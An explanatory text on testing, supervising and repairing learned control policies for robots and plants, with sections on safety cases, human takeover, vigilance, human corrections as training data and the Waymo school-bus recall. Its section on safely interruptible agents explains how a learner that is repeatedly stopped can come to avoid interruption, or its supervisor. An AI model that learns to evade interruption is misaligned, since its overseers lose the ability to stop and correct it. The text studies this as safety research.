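In tests on a simulated paper mill and a simulated chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies DEPLOY-RL released were unsafe, meaning they failed in more than 5% of the contract's conditions. For the best competing method, 8.6% of released policies were unsafe. DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. Its search needed 152 simulated runs, compared with 185 to 320 for other methods.

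The formal guarantee, that at most 10% of all policies will be both unsafe and released, is weaker than these results. If the rule released only 20% of policies, half of those could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the contract matching real conditions. With a 30% mismatch, the share of unsafe policies among those released rose to 19.4%, though regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%.

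Jang and colleagues recommend combining the rule with *shadow mode*, in which the policy receives live data and the software records the policy's commands without carrying them out. It can reveal strange commands, but not how the plant would have responded to them.

### Testing a pipeline part by part

Engineers can test a fixed utility pipeline as a whole, but they can also check its parts separately. For the cart, they can compare the estimator's output with distances marked on the floor, time the optimiser and measure how quickly the brakes slow the cart.

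Suppose the distance estimate is off by at most 0.05 m, and the brakes deliver at least 3.8 m/s² instead of the 4 in the model. Stopping from 2 m/s then takes 0.53 m instead of 0.5 m, so the two errors bring the cart at most about 0.08 m closer to the wall than planned. Adding 0.08 m to the required clearance covers both. If a mechanic replaces the brakes, the engineers can repeat only the brake test and a few complete runs, but if they retrain the policy, they have to repeat all its tests.

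Measuring a quantity also gives more information than counting failures. If the deceleration in 20 test stops is always between 3.9 and 4.1 m/s², the brakes are very unlikely to deliver only 3 m/s² on the same floor. But if a learned policy completes 20 runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be 14%.

Separate tests can miss problems that arise only in combination, such as an estimator that is accurate while the cart coasts but lags when it brakes hard. They also don't show whether the cost function matches what people want. If the estimator is a neural network that processes camera images, it needs statistical testing much as a policy does. But each of its outputs has a correct value, the true distance, so testers can grade its output for every image. For a policy, several actions may be acceptable at the same moment, and testers often have to wait until the end of the run to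 learn whether one was a mistake. A safety filter makes part of the system easier to verify, because engineers can check the filter and the fallback controller without the policy.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-stage procedure, AMLAS-RL, for building one. Developers define the policy's role and its hazards, write safety requirements, plan the training and tests, and train the policy. An independent team then verifies the policy with tests the developers haven't seen. In the last stage, the policy is tested within the complete system. If the policy fails a requirement, the project returns to an earlier stage.

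In one example, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of runs, collide with an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

| Test | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

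The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two of its targets when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the planning stage. The verifiers found the problem only because they thought to test those starting positions.

Other steps of the argument also rest on judgement. The developers accepted a rate of 60.2% over 1,000 runs as meeting the 60% requirement, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 63%. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applied to every run, but the tests checked only the average, which was 15.9, so many runs could have exceeded the limit. The example also assumes that the simulator represents the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly.

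In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) worry that a safety case written to support a claim can reinforce its authors' bias. Their framework, SAFE-RL (unrelated to the failure detector SAFE), therefore requires developers to answer 17 questions about readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control, and to justify each answer.

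Three specialists tried the questions on their own projects. One question was whether the system could detect situations outside its training. One specialist described measuring how far each observation lay from the training data. Another had no complete answer and assumed the project's drone would already have some form of anomaly detection. Asking such questions can expose a gap, but someone still has to decide whether the answer is good enough.

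### Machines sold in the EU

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires a third party, not only the manufacturer, to assess safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A learned person detector that triggers a forklift's emergency brake would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a policy that only steers the forklift would, or whether the wording covers networks whose weights stay frozen after training.

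The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* adds that there is no transition period, so the old directive covers only machines placed on the market before that date.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead. Ståhl and Romani argue that technical standards can't replace legal protection in the meantime. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors or the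 training data were at fault.

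## Human supervision and repair after release

No test finds every fault, so people still have to supervise a policy in use, take over when it gets into trouble and repair it afterwards. How much a supervisor can do depends largely on how fast the policy acts.

### Reaction time and takeover

If a policy makes 50 decisions a second and its supervisor needs two seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, the policy makes another 100 decisions in that time. A cart driven by this policy at 2 m/s travels 4 m before the button is pressed and another 0.5 m before it stops, so the supervisor can prevent a collision with a wall only if the problem is visible when the cart is at least 4.5 m away. The plasma controller at DIII-D acts every 250 microseconds, or 8,000 times in two seconds. The cooling software in Google's data centres made one decision every five minutes, which gave operators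 time to examine each one.

Taking over a machine is slower than stopping it, because the person first has to work out what the machine is doing and what is around it. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car at 70 mph, with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and in the longest case the car would have travelled about 800 m at that speed. A machine that relies on human takeover therefore has to stay safe until the person is ready, for example by using a fallback controller that brings it to a stop.

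The wait gets longer if one person supervises many robots. If 15 robots each need two minutes of help an hour, that person is busy half the time, and nearly half of all requests arrive while the supervisor is helping another robot.

For a fast policy, most useful supervision happens before or after the movement. People can set the limits that a safety filter enforces. They can authorise occasional decisions, such as which object an arm should pick up or whether a new version of the policy goes into use. They can take over slow processes like cooling, or a fast machine that has already stopped safely. They can also review recordings without a deadline, and may find a smoothly executed mistake that no detector flagged. Reviewers need the instruction, the sensor readings, the commands and a record of who was in control at each moment.

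### Attention during long watches

A supervisor may also miss the problem altogether. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators overlooked signals. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one jump in six in the first half hour and more than one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

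People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a particular kind of object. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This suggests that as a policy improves, its supervisor will miss a larger share of the remaining failures, though the figures don't apply directly because searching still images differs from watching a robot.

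Shorter shifts help supervisors stay alert, and staged failures can too. Airport security services already use this method with screeners, inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images. A failure detector can also direct a supervisor's attention, if most of its alarms are real.

### Corrections as training data

When a person takes over from a robot, the recording shows both a situation the policy handled badly and a better way to handle it. Correcting the policy this way is also easier than with DAgger, because the person demonstrates the movement instead of naming each command.

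HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo, Sergey Levine and colleagues published in 2024, uses such corrections for reinforcement learning on real robot arms. The policy starts with a small set of demonstrations and then practises the task, while a person watches and takes over with a hand-held controller when necessary. A classifier computes the reward from camera images. The tasks included inserting memory modules into a motherboard, fitting a timing belt with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower.

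The policies reached near-perfect success rates after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, their success rate was twice that of imitation learning, and they finished the tasks 1.8 times as fast. They could become faster than the person because the reward let them improve on the demonstrations. The person corrected them less often as training went on. When the researchers supplied extra demonstrations but no corrections, the policies did much worse.

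These results are impressive, but each policy learned a single task in a laboratory, with a person watching throughout. Shithil and Liu (2026) point out in *SEVI* that complex tasks can still require long sessions of continuous monitoring, resets and corrections, which makes the approach hard to scale.

### Labelling a rescued run

Suppose a robot tilts a plug and pushes it against the edge of a socket. A person then takes over, backs the plug off, straightens it and inserts it. If the developers label the whole recording as a success and train the policy to imitate it, the policy also learns to tilt the plug and push. The developers therefore need to treat the robot's actions before the takeover differently from the person's correction.

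| Part of the recording | Should the policy imitate it? | What it indicates about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Yes, if the run was going well | Low risk |
| Moments before the takeover | No | High risk, even though no accident followed |
| Handover | No | Little, since the person is still getting control |
| Recovery | Yes, when in similar trouble | Risk that falls as the robot returns to normal |

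The start of the dangerous part is hard to identify. If the policy makes ten decisions a second and the person needs two seconds to react, the mistake happened at least 20 steps before the takeover. A label that covers only the last five steps would leave the mistake marked as good behaviour.

HIL-SERL keeps one store of demonstrations and another of general experience. It adds the person's actions to both, and the policy's own actions only to the second. Its developers advise against long interventions that carry the task through to success, because the critic may then overestimate the value of the states that led to the intervention. Sirius, an imitation learning system that Huihan Liu, Yuke Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the corrections half of the total training weight and gives no weight to the moments just before them.

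Estimating risk requires a further label. Shithil and Liu train a critic to predict safety violations using the rule

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if a violation occurs at this step and 0 otherwise. The rule passes the risk of a violation back to the actions that led to it. With γ = 0.9, an action that always leads to a violation five steps later gets a risk of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. But if a person always takes over in time, no violation occurs, c stays at 0, and the critic has no evidence that the earlier actions were dangerous. A good supervisor would thus make the policy look safer than it is. Developers can prevent this by marking a necessary takeover as a violation in the risk data.

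Shithil and Liu train a separate recovery policy using only human demonstrations of how to get from near-failures back to safe positions. While the main policy practises, the recovery policy replaces any action that the critic rates as too risky or too unfamiliar to judge. In two simulated tasks and a real one, inserting a USB plug, the method had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than earlier methods with a recovery policy. It reduces the need for a person to intervene, but Shithil and Liu say it can't guarantee zero violations.

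### How being stopped can bias learning

Interruptions can also teach a policy unintended behaviour. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), using the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Say that sorting earns 6 points and fetching earns 10. On half of its trips outside, it starts to rain and a person stops the robot and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching then earns only 5 points on average, and a robot that learns from these results learns to stay indoors. Its owner wanted to protect it from the rain and still considers fetching more important.

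Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two classic rules both update an estimate Q(s, a) of the return after action a in state s, but they aim at different targets:

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ · max over a of Q(s′, a)

In Sarsa, a′ is the action the robot carries out next, even if a person forced it. Once the robot is outside, fetching has a value of 10 and returning empty-handed has a value of 0. Sarsa averages the two, weighted by how often each occurs, so with γ = 1 it values going outside at 5. Q-learning uses the best available action, fetching, so it values going outside at 10.

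Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, interruptions don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa doesn't. A modified Sarsa has it because its target uses the action the policy would have chosen instead of the one a person forced.

The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state, so the robot cannot learn the value of fetching if a person stops it on every trip. The data must also record the action the robot carried out. If the log records "fetch" when a person made the robot return, fetching appears to earn nothing half the time, and Q-learning becomes biased as well.

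The result for Q-learning also assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so it doesn't cover neural networks. HIL-SERL's critic still follows the same principle, since its target uses the next action the current policy would choose. Methods such as PPO, which learn from the results of whole stretches of a run, can penalize the actions before a stop. Developers can reduce this bias by ending the recorded run at the takeover and using the critic's estimate for the rest.

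A safely interruptible robot keeps going out in the rain, so someone has to keep stopping it. If rain damages the robot, the reward or a constraint has to account for that damage. Penalising the policy for being stopped would encourage it to avoid its supervisor instead of the rain. Discouraging overrides can backfire even when no person is involved, as it did for Cinun and Hu's four-legged robot.

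### Repairing a learned policy

Once a fault is known, an engineer can often repair a pipeline by editing its written objective or its model. Repairing a learned policy usually requires new data and retraining, and the same weights produce both the faulty action and the good ones.

Suppose the cart hits the wall because worn brakes slow it at only 2 m/s². After retraining on such cases, the policy brakes fully from 1.0 m away. With good brakes, the cart now stops 0.5 m from the wall and misses the 0.2 m target it used to meet. The policy can avoid this if it has also learned to ease off when the cart slows quickly. *Catastrophic forgetting* is an extreme form of this problem, in which a network loses old skills while it learns new ones. Developers counter it by mixing old data with the new.

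A retrained policy can fail less often overall and still fail in situations that the old policy handled correctly. For example, the old policy might fail in 20 of 1,000 simulated situations and the retrained one in 10, but four of those 10 may be new failures. Developers therefore have to compare the two policies case by case and also run new tests.

Retraining and testing take time, so developers often need a quick repair in the meantime. They can go back to the previous version, tighten the safety filter, or restrict where and when the machine operates.

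### Waymo's school-bus recall

Repairs are hard to verify, even when a company has a large fleet and a regulator is monitoring it. In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported a recall to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its cars had stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then driven on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The driving software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. The report doesn't attribute the fault to machine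 learning, but it shows how a change to one part of a system can alter behaviour elsewhere.

The first known incident happened on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

Violations continued. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 by 20 November, five of them after Waymo's 5 November letter saying that updates were in place. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five cases may still have been running the old software. That can't explain the later cases, which brought the total to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School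 Buses*.

In one of these later cases, a person made the mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had stopped and could wait, so reaction time wasn't the problem. A better driving policy alone wouldn't prevent a mistaken human authorisation. The software could, for example, refuse to pass a bus while the car's cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers.

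On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will examine whether Waymo's fix for the school bus violations was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query can lead to a demand for another recall, but it isn't a finding that the fix failed.

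Both statements can be true. The later incidents may have happened mainly before March, and a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation. NHTSA has also kept the incident total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If NHTSA kept counting until it opened the query, the period after the fix included roughly 35 school weeks. Even if incidents per school week had fallen by 70%, most would still have come after the fix. The regulator's statement therefore shows that the problem continued, but not whether the fix reduced it.

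Austin's school district had asked for a simpler remedy, that Waymo stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, but Quartz reports that Waymo refused. Waymo did accept restrictions in a separate recall over cars that could drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 while it developed the full remedy.

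### Should a released policy keep learning?

Most developers freeze a policy's weights at release and retrain it when its performance drops. Behdin and colleagues argue that a policy should instead keep learning wherever a trustworthy reward is still available, because parts wear out, people change their goals, new situations arise, and the policy's own actions alter its surroundings. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen policy failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

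Their main commercial examples are Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits, and Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from users' reactions in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. This led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft's system learns from completed matches and added over $30 million a year in revenue.

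These are real gains, but a bad decision in either system only means that a programmer ignores a suggestion or a passenger waits longer. A robot can injure someone, and its reward often comes from sensors or a reward model that can be wrong. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a degraded sensor can corrupt the learning signal. A policy that keeps learning also has more time to find any flaw in the reward.

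The best argument for freezing a policy's weights is that a test result applies only to the weights tested. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs without a failure, or 50 hours on one robot at a minute per run. If the weights changed every two hours, as Cursor Tab's do, developers would need 25 robots running around the clock to test every version.

Behdin and colleagues reply that frozen policies aren't safe either, because they degrade or need people to step in. This is a fair point, since testing a policy with new brakes reveals little about how it will handle worn ones. The researchers recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. Before rolling out its new system globally, Lyft repeatedly switched between it and the old one in live use to compare them. On a physical machine, developers could also let a policy learn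 only within limits that a fixed safety filter enforces, or let it adapt a single quantity, such as the estimated brake strength, within a range they have tested.

Periodic retraining is another compromise. Behdin and colleagues object that people then decide when and how the policy changes, which limits it to what people already know. Those who prefer frozen policies see that decision as the safeguard. Waymo's recall shows that a validated release can still leave a problem unsolved. But because Waymo had changed the software on known dates, NHTSA could divide the incidents into those before and after 17 November. Behdin and colleagues want developers to treat saved models as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". But for a robot that might hurt someone, investigators would need a saved copy of every set of weights and a record of when each controlled the robot.
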